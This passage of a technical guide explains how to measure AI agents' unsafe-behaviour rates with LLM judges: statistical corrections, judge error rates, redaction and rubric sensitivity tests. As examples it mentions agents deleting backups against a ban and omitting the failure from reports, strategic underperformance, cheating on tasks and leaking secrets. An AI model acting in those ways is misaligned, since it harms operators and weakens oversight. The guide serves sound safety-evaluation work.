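Lee and colleagues also compared corrected judges with human labels alone. Under their formula for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with unlimited test traces, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives a lower variance than human labels only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 99%, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels at any true rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels.

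So for rare behaviour, the judge is usually more useful for finding traces that people should read. In the earlier plan, raters labelled all 60 flagged traces and a random quarter of the rest, for a total of 295 labels. This gave an estimate of 15 unsafe traces among the 1,000, with a range of about 12 to 30.

### When the labels come from other traces

Evaluators often want to reuse an old calibration set, but doing so can reverse the ranking of the methods. On the original 250 traces, the judge's misses and false alarms cancelled out, so the rectifier is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves the 6% rate unchanged.

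Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan-Gladen. In a simulation, they held the true rate in the test set at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while the basic form of prediction-powered inference did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to some changes of this kind. Rogan-Gladen's result holds only if the judge's error rates on safe and on unsafe traces are each the same in both sets.

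Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when that condition fails. The key quantity is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, and it measures how much the flagged rate changes with the true rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1. When J is 0, the judge flags safe and unsafe traces equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. J stays the same if "positive" means "correct" or "safe" instead of "unsafe", because the switch only swaps sensitivity and specificity.

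The formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies errors in the inputs. When unsafe traces are rare, a one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points if J is 0.75, 5 points if J is 0.2, and 10 points if J is 0.1. In the example, J is 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.86.

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table gives J with 95% intervals.

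| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

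In biology, the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, using the same prompt for both tested models.

Fiedler then simulated a common shortcut, applying the judge's error rates on an older model to both that model and a new one. Qwen served as the older model, for which the developer already had human labels, and Gemma 3 as the new one. The estimates below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

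| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

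In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, yet the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so a positive J can't change which model comes out ahead. The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and dividing the difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 made it more than two and a half times as large.

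Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right in biology with both judges, but most of its intervals lay entirely above the true difference. No method gave a dependable answer there, as an evaluator could have expected from Gemma 3's low J.

The two papers' formal results are compatible. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the failure rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay fixed. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change those error rates, and Fiedler shows that changing the tested model can change them substantially. Lee and colleagues think fixed error rates are a realistic assumption because evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets, but the biology results are evidence against that view.

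Using the first agent's error rates to correct a second agent's results could mislead a safety evaluator. Suppose the second agent is truly unsafe on 1.0% of traces, slightly better than the first agent's 1.3%. It writes longer logs, and on those the judge has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 93%, so it flags about 7.75% of the traces. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives a corrected rate of 3.7%, which makes the safer agent appear unsafe almost three times as often as the other.

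J is 0.75 for both agents in this example, so comparing J alone would not reveal the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models, but says that an interval including zero is necessary, not sufficient, for applying the same error rates to both. In the maths results, both intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still favoured the wrong model. When unsafe behaviour is rare, evaluators should compare specificity directly.

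With a random sample of each model's own test traces, an evaluator doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates carry over from another set, and PPI++ is a good method for using that sample. An evaluator with only an enriched or older set should use Rogan-Gladen and state that assumption. The earlier specificity check, with 200 random traces from the new model, would test the most important part of the assumption.

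### When to withhold a corrected rate

A corrected rate can look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies, so evaluators should sometimes publish the judge's flags and error rates without a corrected rate.

The clearest case against using the correction is a J whose interval includes zero, as for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers. Fiedler sets no minimum above that. The correction amplifies errors gradually more as J falls, so a J of 0.2 with hundreds of labels may deserve more trust than a J of 0.4 with thirty. Raw rates are also unreliable when J is low. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts implied accuracies of 72% and 70% for models that were right 33% and 31% of the time. The raw difference between the models was almost exactly right only because the two errors cancelled.

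Too few safe labels can also make the correction meaningless. If the judge passes 38 of 40 safe traces, the measured specificity is 95%, but the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 99%. That implies 10 to 170 false alarms per 1,000 safe traces, so false alarms could explain a small share of the evaluator's 60 flags or all of them.

Disputed reference labels can distort the corrected rate just as much. Suppose a second panel reviewed the judge's 10 false alarms and decided that 4 were unsafe. Relabelling those 4 of the 250 traces would raise sensitivity to 81%, specificity to 97% and the corrected rate from 1.3% to 3.7%. None of the intervals above accounts for this. If raters disagree about such cases, the evaluator should report a corrected rate for each reading of the rubric, or omit it.

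The evaluator should explain an estimate below 0 or above 1 before truncating it. If the judge had flagged 40 of the 1,000 traces, the formula would give −1.3%. Chance could easily produce that, and the evaluator could report an upper limit, but reporting "0% unsafe" would be misleading. If the judge had flagged only 10, the formula would give −5.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain that, and the judge probably raises fewer false alarms on the test traces than it did on the calibration set. The old error rates would then not apply, and the evaluator would need new labels.

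In the running example, the corrected rate is worth publishing if its interval appears with it. The estimate of 1.3% is a weak basis for ranking this model against another, but the upper limit of 5.5% helps readers decide whether the risk is tolerable. The lower limit is zero, so false alarms alone could explain all 60 flags. Reading the flagged traces would settle whether they do.

### Which numbers to publish together

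In a closing checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to name the estimator, describe the calibration design, and report the judge's error rates and J with intervals. A complete entry for the running example would look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw result | 60 of 1,000 traces flagged (6.0%) |
| Calibration counts | 40 of 50 unsafe traces flagged; 190 of 200 safe traces passed |
| Source of the calibration traces | Which model and tasks they came from, and whether the sample was random or enriched |
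| Judge quality | Sensitivity 80% (67% to 89%); specificity 95% (91% to 97%); J 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) |
| Corrected rate | 1.3% (0 to 5.5%), Rogan-Gladen estimate with the Lang-Reiczigel interval |
| Assumption | The judge's error rates on the calibration traces also hold for the test traces |
| What the interval covers | Chance in the choice of test and calibration traces; new seeds and reworded tasks would add more |
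| Comparison with another model | Separate error rates and J for each model, and an interval for the difference between their corrected rates |

The counts matter most because readers can use them to recalculate everything else, including the corrected rate under a different specificity. Fiedler advises comparing two models by resampling their results on the same tasks together. Two models often fail on the same tasks, so an interval that treats their results as unrelated gets the uncertainty in the difference wrong.

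## Testing what changes when parts of the trace are removed

The judge's error rates describe its performance on traces in one form. In the running example, the software leaves out the agent's reasoning and cuts each tool result after 2,000 characters. If the reasoning were included, the judge might catch more than 80% of the unsafe traces, or it might raise more false alarms. To find out, an evaluator can have the judge score the same traces with and without the reasoning. This measures *redaction sensitivity*, which is how much the verdicts change when software removes, masks or summarises parts of a trace.

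### Six kinds of redaction

| Redaction | Usual reason | Verdicts most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the agent's visible reasoning | The developer keeps it confidential, or the evaluator wants a verdict on actions alone | Deception, cheating and deliberate underperformance |
| Removing or summarising tool results | They are long or contain private data | Whether an attempt succeeded, and whether the agent reported it honestly |
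| Removing the governing instructions | The scanning tool drops system messages by default, or the operator keeps its prompt secret | Broken rules and missing permission |
| Masking the tested model's name | The judge might favour or mark down a particular developer's models | Borderline cases and comparisons between models |
| Replacing hazardous or private text with placeholders | Privacy, security, or a judge that refuses to read the text | Whether a reply gave real help with a crime, or an agent leaked a real secret |
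| Cutting long traces | Cost, or the judge's input limit | Anything that depends on the missing stretch |

Redaction can remove evidence that an agent broke a rule or evidence that it had permission to act. Removing the system message from the server agent's trace hides the violation. Suppose that in another trace, the operator lifts the ban halfway through and the agent then deletes the backups. If the software keeps the original ban but cuts the later message, the judge will probably flag an agent that did nothing wrong. Redaction can therefore raise the unsafe rate as well as lower it.

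Removing a tool result can make an agent look worse in one respect and better in another. Without the "permission denied" error, the server agent's trace shows a command to delete the backups, followed by a report that the clean-up is complete. The judge may then conclude that the backups are gone, which would change a safe verdict to unsafe under a rubric based on actual damage. The judge would also lose the evidence that the agent left a failure out of its report. A summary such as "the agent ran several clean-up commands" could hide both the failure and its omission from the report.

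A model's reasoning matters most when the same actions could have different motives. For example, a model that fails a task on purpose may give the same wrong answer as one that can't do it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also detected many cases of cheating.

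Placeholders can hide a leak if they are too vague. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a model that refused to disclose a dummy secret but repeated it while explaining its refusal. If software had replaced the secret with "[removed]", a judge would have seen only a refusal. A placeholder such as "[secret 1]", used wherever the secret appears, would keep the leak visible without revealing the secret.

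Masking the model's name usually removes the least evidence, but sometimes the name is needed to recognise misconduct. With names masked, an agent that poses as a different model or steers customers towards its own developer's products may appear to have done nothing wrong.

### The paired test

The test uses one judge and one set of labelled traces:

1. Take traces that raters labelled after reading them in full.
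2. Have the judge score the full traces.
3. Have it score the redacted traces, with the same model version, prompt, rubric, settings and parsing rules.
4. Have it score the full traces a second time, to see how often its verdicts change when nothing is missing.
5. Have it score a control version, which contains placeholders but keeps all the relevant evidence.

A marker such as "[text removed]" might itself change the judge's verdict, because the judge could treat it as a sign that somebody is hiding something. The control tests for this by using the same marker to replace text that has no bearing on the verdict, such as start-up messages. If the control changes as many verdicts as the real redaction, the marker is probably responsible.

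*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used a different control, which separates relevant text from extra text. The judge looked for errors in answers that other models had written from retrieved passages.

| What the judge read with the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| Passages from a different question, of similar length | 76% | 20.9 |
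| The correct passages | 92% | 7.5 |

When given the wrong passages, the judge found more errors mainly because it flagged more problems overall. An evaluator who looked only at the share of errors found would have mistaken this for an improvement. The equivalent control in an agent evaluation would replace each trace's reasoning with reasoning from another trace.

The judge's prompt has to suit both the full and the redacted trace. A rubric that tells the judge to "consider the agent's reasoning" may confuse it when that reasoning has been removed. The evaluator should also alternate between the conditions rather than run them in separate weeks, in case the provider changes the model in between. The evaluator should count invalid verdicts separately from changed ones, because a judge may refuse to score a hazardous trace but give a verdict once placeholders replace the hazardous content.

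It is best to test each redaction separately and then in the combination the evaluation will use. For example, a ban on touching backups might appear in both the system message and the agent's reasoning. Removing either mention would then change nothing, but removing both would hide the ban.

### A worked example with 200 traces

Suppose the evaluator takes the 50 unsafe traces from the calibration set and a random 150 of the safe ones. The judge scores all 200 with the agent's reasoning included, then without it.

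| Reference label | Traces | Flagged with reasoning | Flagged without reasoning | Changed from unsafe to safe | Changed from safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 48 | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| Safe | 150 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 58 | 48 | 14 | 4 |

Removing the reasoning changes 18 verdicts, a flip rate of 9%. Of these, 14 go from unsafe to safe and 4 go the other way, so the share of traces the judge rates unsafe falls from 29% to 24%.

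McNemar's exact test uses only the 18 traces whose verdicts changed to check whether chance could easily explain the fall. If removing the reasoning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of 18 changes splitting at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 would then be 2 × 4,048 / 262,144, or about 0.03. The 95% interval for the fall is roughly 1 to 9 points.

The test would miss changes that cancel out. If nine verdicts had changed in each direction, the unsafe rate would have stayed the same and the p-value would have been 1, but the flip rate would still have been 9%. The evaluator has to compare a flip rate with the flip rates from the rerun and the control to interpret it.

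| Compared with the first full run | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Flip rate | Change in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning removed | 14 | 4 | 9% | −5 points |
| Full traces scored again | 3 | 3 | 3% | None |
| Placeholders added, evidence kept | 4 | 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 points |

Ordinary noise flips about 3% of verdicts, and the placeholders add little to that. The evaluator can also directly compare the 9% of verdicts that flipped without the reasoning with the 3% that flipped on the rerun. If two traces flipped in both cases, then 16 flipped only without the reasoning and 4 flipped only on the rerun, and the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.01.

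The evaluator needs the reference labels to tell which version gives better verdicts, because none of these figures shows that. In the first table, removing the reasoning lowers sensitivity from 96% to 80% and raises specificity from 93% to 95%. The loss of sensitivity is unlikely to be chance (9 real violations lost their flags and 1 gained one, p of about 0.02), but the gain in specificity could easily be (5 false alarms disappeared and 3 appeared). The same totals of 14 lost flags and 4 new ones could instead have favored removing the reasoning. If 12 of the lost flags and 2 of the new ones had been false alarms, and the rest real violations, removing the reasoning would have reduced false alarms by ten without lowering sensitivity.

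Whether to restore the reasoning also depends on the base rate. If 13 of the 1,000 test traces are truly unsafe, these figures suggest that with the reasoning, the judge would catch about two more violations and raise about 13 more false alarms. An evaluator who reads every flagged trace would probably accept the extra false alarms.

Whichever version the evaluator chooses, the calibration traces and the test traces must have the same form. The judge flagged 6% of the test traces without seeing any reasoning. Correcting that figure with the Rogan-Gladen formula and the error rates measured on full traces would give −0.7%. The result is negative because the judge's false-alarm rate on full traces, 6.7%, is higher than the 6% it flagged.

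Reynolds proposes that evaluators report a judge's "information-state sensitivity", or how much its labels depend on the information it receives, and tested a version of this measure on 54 outputs. Three local models each answered 18 short prompts, most of them about harmless tasks such as whether to print a colour word. Three judges then labelled the outputs with and without a description of the behaviour each prompt called for. For one judge, Mistral Small 24B, removing the description lowered agreement with Reynolds's own labels on policy compliance from 93% to 76%, and the number of violations caught from 6 of 7 to 3. A test this small leaves much more room for chance than a larger one would.

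The other two judges lost only about 2 points each. Reynolds pooled the three results, accounting for the outputs having come from just 18 prompts, and found an average loss of 5.2 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 21.6. The test therefore couldn't establish whether the description helped in general. Safety evaluators have the same problem when many traces come from a few tasks. Reynolds also withheld something closer to an answer key than to part of a trace, so the proposal is more useful to an evaluator of agents than the numbers are.

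### Judges with missing evidence

There is very little direct evidence about redaction in agent safety tests. Kumar and colleagues knew of no earlier study that kept the judge fixed and varied only the information it received across several datasets. Their own seven datasets contain answers, summaries, translations and similar texts, not safety tests of agents. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used agent traces in *AgentLTL* but asked their two judges different questions. *Chain of Risk* scored reasoning and final answers as separate texts. None of these studies measured how often a safety judge changes its verdict when software removes part of an agent's trace, so they give no basis for treating the 9% in the worked example as typical.

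A judge can miss an error when it isn't given the documents the model used. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the model answered that the retrieved passages did not contain enough information. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage listed a range of prices per square foot.

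A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source document. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but scored far lower without the document than Gemini did with it. An evaluator whose software drops the system message should therefore fix the software before paying for a better judge.

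Removing the source sometimes caused false alarms rather than misses. On sentences from news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of the correct ones without the article and 31% with it. It caught 93% of the real errors without the article and 84% with it. In a safety test, a change like this would raise the unsafe rate after redaction, and the evaluator might mistake the extra false alarms for caution.

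The closest parallel to removing a system message comes from a test of instruction following. The judge saw the user's request and a model's response, but not the requirements on format, length and wording. After the model revised its response using the judge's feedback, a program found that the share of requirements the response met had fallen by 8 points. When the model was told to revise without feedback, the share rose by about 6 points. Feedback from a judge that has not seen the requirements can therefore be worse than no feedback, though the test measures the harm from acting on that feedback, not the judge's error rate.

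Some of Kumar and colleagues' other results are less secure. In one comparison, including the source raised the share of errors found, by 26 points, when a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, including the source lowered the share by 3 points, which could be chance. No person checked those matches. The result for the 1,100 claims doesn't have this weakness, because the judges' answers could be compared directly with human labels.

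Elkoussy and Perez asked three models to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, and collected 1,917 traces. In one trace, the agent listed three directories in the charting library matplotlib, opened no files and named a plausible but wrong location. The tool calls make it obvious that the agent was guessing, but a judge that saw only the question and the answer would have to know matplotlib well to spot the mistake.

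A program and an LLM judge each checked the traces. The program tested whether the files and code names in each answer appeared in material the agent had read. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the full trace and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The program marked 20.9% of the answers as supported and the judge marked 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

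A second version of the judge read only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. It agreed with the answer key on 63% of traces under the models' standard prompt and 67% under a stricter one. The 77.6% is not the agreement between the two judges. Their results can't show the effect of removing the trace, because one judge assessed support and the other correctness. For two of the three models, about half of the answers under the standard prompt were correct but failed the program's test of support. A paired test would have required both judges to assess the same thing.

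Removing a model's reasoning can change the behaviour under evaluation as well as the evidence. *Chain of Risk* gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, most of them from collections of harmful requests. Two judges scored the reasoning and the final answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). The study calls a case a "leak" if the reasoning scores 4 or more on some principle and the answer does not, and an "escape" if the reverse is true. In one leak, a model considered how to poison somebody before refusing to help.

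Before comparing verdicts on the full trace with verdicts on the refusal alone, an evaluator has to decide whether the rubric covers the model's reasoning or only what the user receives. If it covers the reasoning, a judge that sees only the refusal will miss any harmful text there. If it covers only what the user receives, the refusal is safe whatever the reasoning contains. Without this decision, the flip rate will combine verdicts that changed because the judge lost evidence with verdicts that changed because the definition of "unsafe" changed.

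All 15 models had a higher average score for their reasoning than for their answers, but the largest gap was only 0.0278 points. An evaluator can tell little from that gap about how many verdicts would flip. It could come from tiny differences on most prompts, or from a single principle's score jumping from 1 to 5 on one prompt in seven. The evaluator also needs the number of leaks and escapes.

### When more context makes the judge worse

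Giving the judge more text can lower its accuracy. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues added a correct, human-written summary to the article the judge saw. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from 77% to 62%, and the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it treated true statements as errors when the human summary didn't mention them. On questions with a single correct answer, adding the answer helped. There are usually many safe ways to do a task, so a judge shown an example of a "good" trace could wrongly flag safe actions that aren't in the example.

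Length alone did less damage. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the correct source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. On summaries of long documents, though, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 69% to 70%. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered accuracy to 67%, even though most of the restatements were faithful. This is a reason to test summaries of tool results before relying on them.

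Short extracts can work if they contain the right passages. When the judge read only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it read the full source. But choosing extracts this way could fail on an agent's trace. The server agent's final report mentions only a completed clean-up, so the closest passages would be about deleting old logs, and the judge might never see the command to delete the backups.

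An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a judge about what the agent did or why. Instructions, tool calls and tool results are a better record of events, and a judge should normally receive all three. Whether to include the reasoning is harder to decide, because it is the agent's own account but may contain the only evidence of intent. The evaluator can have the judge score each trace with and without the reasoning, then send the traces where the two scores disagree to human raters. In the worked example, the raters would read 18 of the 200 traces.

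### Redaction before publication

Redaction can change the verdicts if it happens before judging. If the judge and the raters have already worked from the full traces, redacting them for publication leaves the verdicts unchanged but limits what readers can check. Readers can't tell which happened if a report only describes its traces as "redacted".

METR redacted parts of its report on GPT-5 before publishing it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the omissions in an online comment: details of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

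The list is useful because it shows readers what kinds of material are missing, including some evidence from traces. They still have to trust METR that the omissions made no difference. METR also disclosed in its later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, so METR could examine material that most readers will never see.

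A statement from an independent third party, which STREAM suggests for sensitive details, would be more convincing. For redacted traces, the third party could compare a random sample of the originals with the published versions. If they checked 60 pairs and found none in which the redaction hid the grounds for the verdict, they could say with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 5% of traces. Reporting that result would be much more informative than saying only that they reviewed the redactions and found them appropriate.

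The evaluator should also run the judge on the published versions of the traces. Suppose it flagged 60 of the 1,000 original traces, but only 56 after the software replaced customers' names and passwords with placeholders. An outsider who rescores the public files should expect about 56 flags, but might mistake the difference for an error in the original evaluation if the report gives only the first count. The report can give both counts, list the traces whose verdicts changed, and state who removed the text, who had to approve the removal and whether anyone outside the team read the originals.

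## Testing sensitivity to format, style and instructions

Adding blank lines to a trace, or rewording a rule without changing its meaning, should not change any verdict, whereas redaction should change some because it removes evidence. The paired test used for redaction can check this. But a judge that passed every trace would give the same verdicts before and after these edits, so the evaluator also needs edits that should change the verdict. For the server agent, whose attempt on the backups failed, the edits might look like this:

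| What changes | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the trace | Blank lines between the tool calls | Verdict stays "unsafe" |
| The agent's conduct | The agent leaves the backup folder alone | "Unsafe" becomes "safe" |
| Wording of the rubric | "Must not access" becomes "is prohibited from accessing" | Verdict stays "unsafe" |
| The rule itself | Only actual damage now counts as unsafe | "Unsafe" becomes "safe" |

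A report should give a separate flip rate for each kind of edit.

### Edited answers and agent traces

The Judge Reliability Harness, software that Dev and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, automates both kinds of test. Evaluators supply their own judge, rubric and data, and a language model edits the answers. Some edits change only the spacing, indentation, wording or length of an answer, and these should not change the correct label. Another edit rewrites the answer so that its correct label reverses. The harness also submits unchanged copies to test how consistently the judge scores the same text.

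Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They used three sets of written answers: FORTRESS, on threats to national security and public safety; HarmBench, on harmful requests; and PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label or score.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
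|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout, three kinds | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Label reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

These percentages measure how often the judge matches the expected label, not how often it repeats its verdict on the original. A judge that mislabels an answer and then mislabels the reformatted copy in the same way fails the layout test even though its verdict didn't change. On HarmBench, the judges matched the expected label only 68% of the time with no edit, so the layout edits lowered that rate by about 7 to 18 points, not 38 to 50. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected label more often on two of the three layout edits than on the unchanged copies. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting generally disrupts judges more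 than paraphrase does, but the low scores on unchanged text make that hard to establish. An evaluator who wants to know the effect of layout should count how often the judge's verdict differs from the one it gave the original.

The samples are also small, with ten items from each text benchmark (though HarmBench scores such as 53.33% and 93.33% fit 15 items, not 10). If a judge gets 7 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 40% to 89%.

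The harness can also edit individual messages in agent transcripts. The 32 edited transcripts mentioned earlier came from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. People had to rework 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to contain violations, mainly because the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered with the edits.

| Judge | Traces edited to contain violations | Corrected traces |
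|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.75% | 93.75% |

Claude Opus 4.5 caught the fewest violations, 11 of 16, but the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 44% to 86%. That overlaps widely with the interval for the judges that caught 14 of 16, which is 64% to 97%. The result is a good reason to test Opus 4.5 further, but not to reject it. Estimating its catch rate to within about 10 points either way would take about 80 violating traces.

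### Apologies and other surface features

Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether 11 judges did this. They showed the judges 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts and asked them to choose the safer answer or declare a tie.

The first test used pairs of answers that were identical except that one opened with an added apology and refusal, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy (wins minus losses) was 97%. Command R preferred the copy without the apology, with a net preference of −49%, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

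The second, more realistic test compared answers from two different models, then added the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points, enough to decide many comparisons. Longer wording changed win rates by at most 2 points, and invented citations lowered them by up to 8. Swapping the order of the answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but this effect can't occur when a judge labels one trace at a time.

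The judges agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement were not consistently less sensitive to surface features. This makes sense if most of the safe answers in the human-labelled set also contain apologies, because a judge could then match the raters' choices by favouring apologies rather than by assessing safety.

Panels of judges helped, and the best one was much steadier than most single judges, although apologies and order still affected its verdicts. It took a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked these models partly because the last two had opposite biases about order. They based the choice on results from the same tests, so the panel would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

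All 11 judges are now old, and their individual scores are weak evidence about current models. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that is closer to ordinary safety scoring, because its judges labelled single replies. The test added framing text around 600 replies without altering the replies, then compared how often each judge's verdicts changed with how often the judge disagreed with itself on repeated runs. The framing had little effect on most of the eight judges but a large effect on a few. One kind of framing changed about a fifth of one judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts and hardly any of another's.

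With the same model, a shorter rubric with an instruction to grade only harmful content cut that largest effect about tenfold. The original rubric already included an instruction to ignore tone, so finding one in a published prompt is not evidence that it works. Zhou and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized judges and no agent traces. An evaluator of agents can run a version of the test with little effort by adding a courteous sentence to the final report in each labelled trace and scoring the traces again.

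### When the definition of "unsafe" changes

A judge whose verdicts are unaffected by apologies may still fail to follow the rubric. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a standard definition of safety and then two altered ones. The first altered definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The second was stricter and classed any mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, including neutral requests for information. The judges mostly labelled users' requests, in several languages.

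On the multilingual set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed about 5% of theirs on average. When Alloula and colleagues removed the definition, accuracy under the standard definition stayed about the same. The judges were evidently applying a notion of safety learned in training, which happened to match the standard definition.

A judge can agree with the raters on 92% of the 250 calibration traces without using the rubric, if the rubric matches how the judge would have scored them anyway. The evaluator then can't infer from this agreement how the judge would apply an unusual rule.

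Two controls suggest that the judges understood the new definitions but did not apply them. In one, the only unsafe topic was ball sports, and most judges labelled every example correctly. The exceptions were the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, which mislabelled 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. In the other, Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety. The judges then adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly.

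Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, but they tested a different kind of policy change. When they switched judges of agent traces from a strict policy to a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. They kept the same categories of risk and relaxed the threshold, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe, which conflicts more directly with a judge's training. Weng and colleagues also measured the direction of the changes, not whether the right traces changed, so a judge that simply became more lenient about everything would do well on their test.

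An evaluator can check both points with the calibration set. Suppose 18 of the 50 unsafe traces contain only failed attempts, and the judge flagged 15 of those 18. Under a rule that counts only actual damage, all 18 should be labeled safe and the other 232 labels should not change. If the judge still flags 12 of the 15, it is largely applying its own standard. If it stops flagging all 15 but also stops flagging ten traces with real damage, it has become more lenient without following the rule.

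The opposite change is also worth testing, because the Haiku judge in *OpenSkillRisk* treated failed attempts as harmless even though its prompt required it to count them. Neutral labels may help with rules like this, but using them creates a new judge prompt, so the evaluator has to measure the error rates again.

### Rating scales

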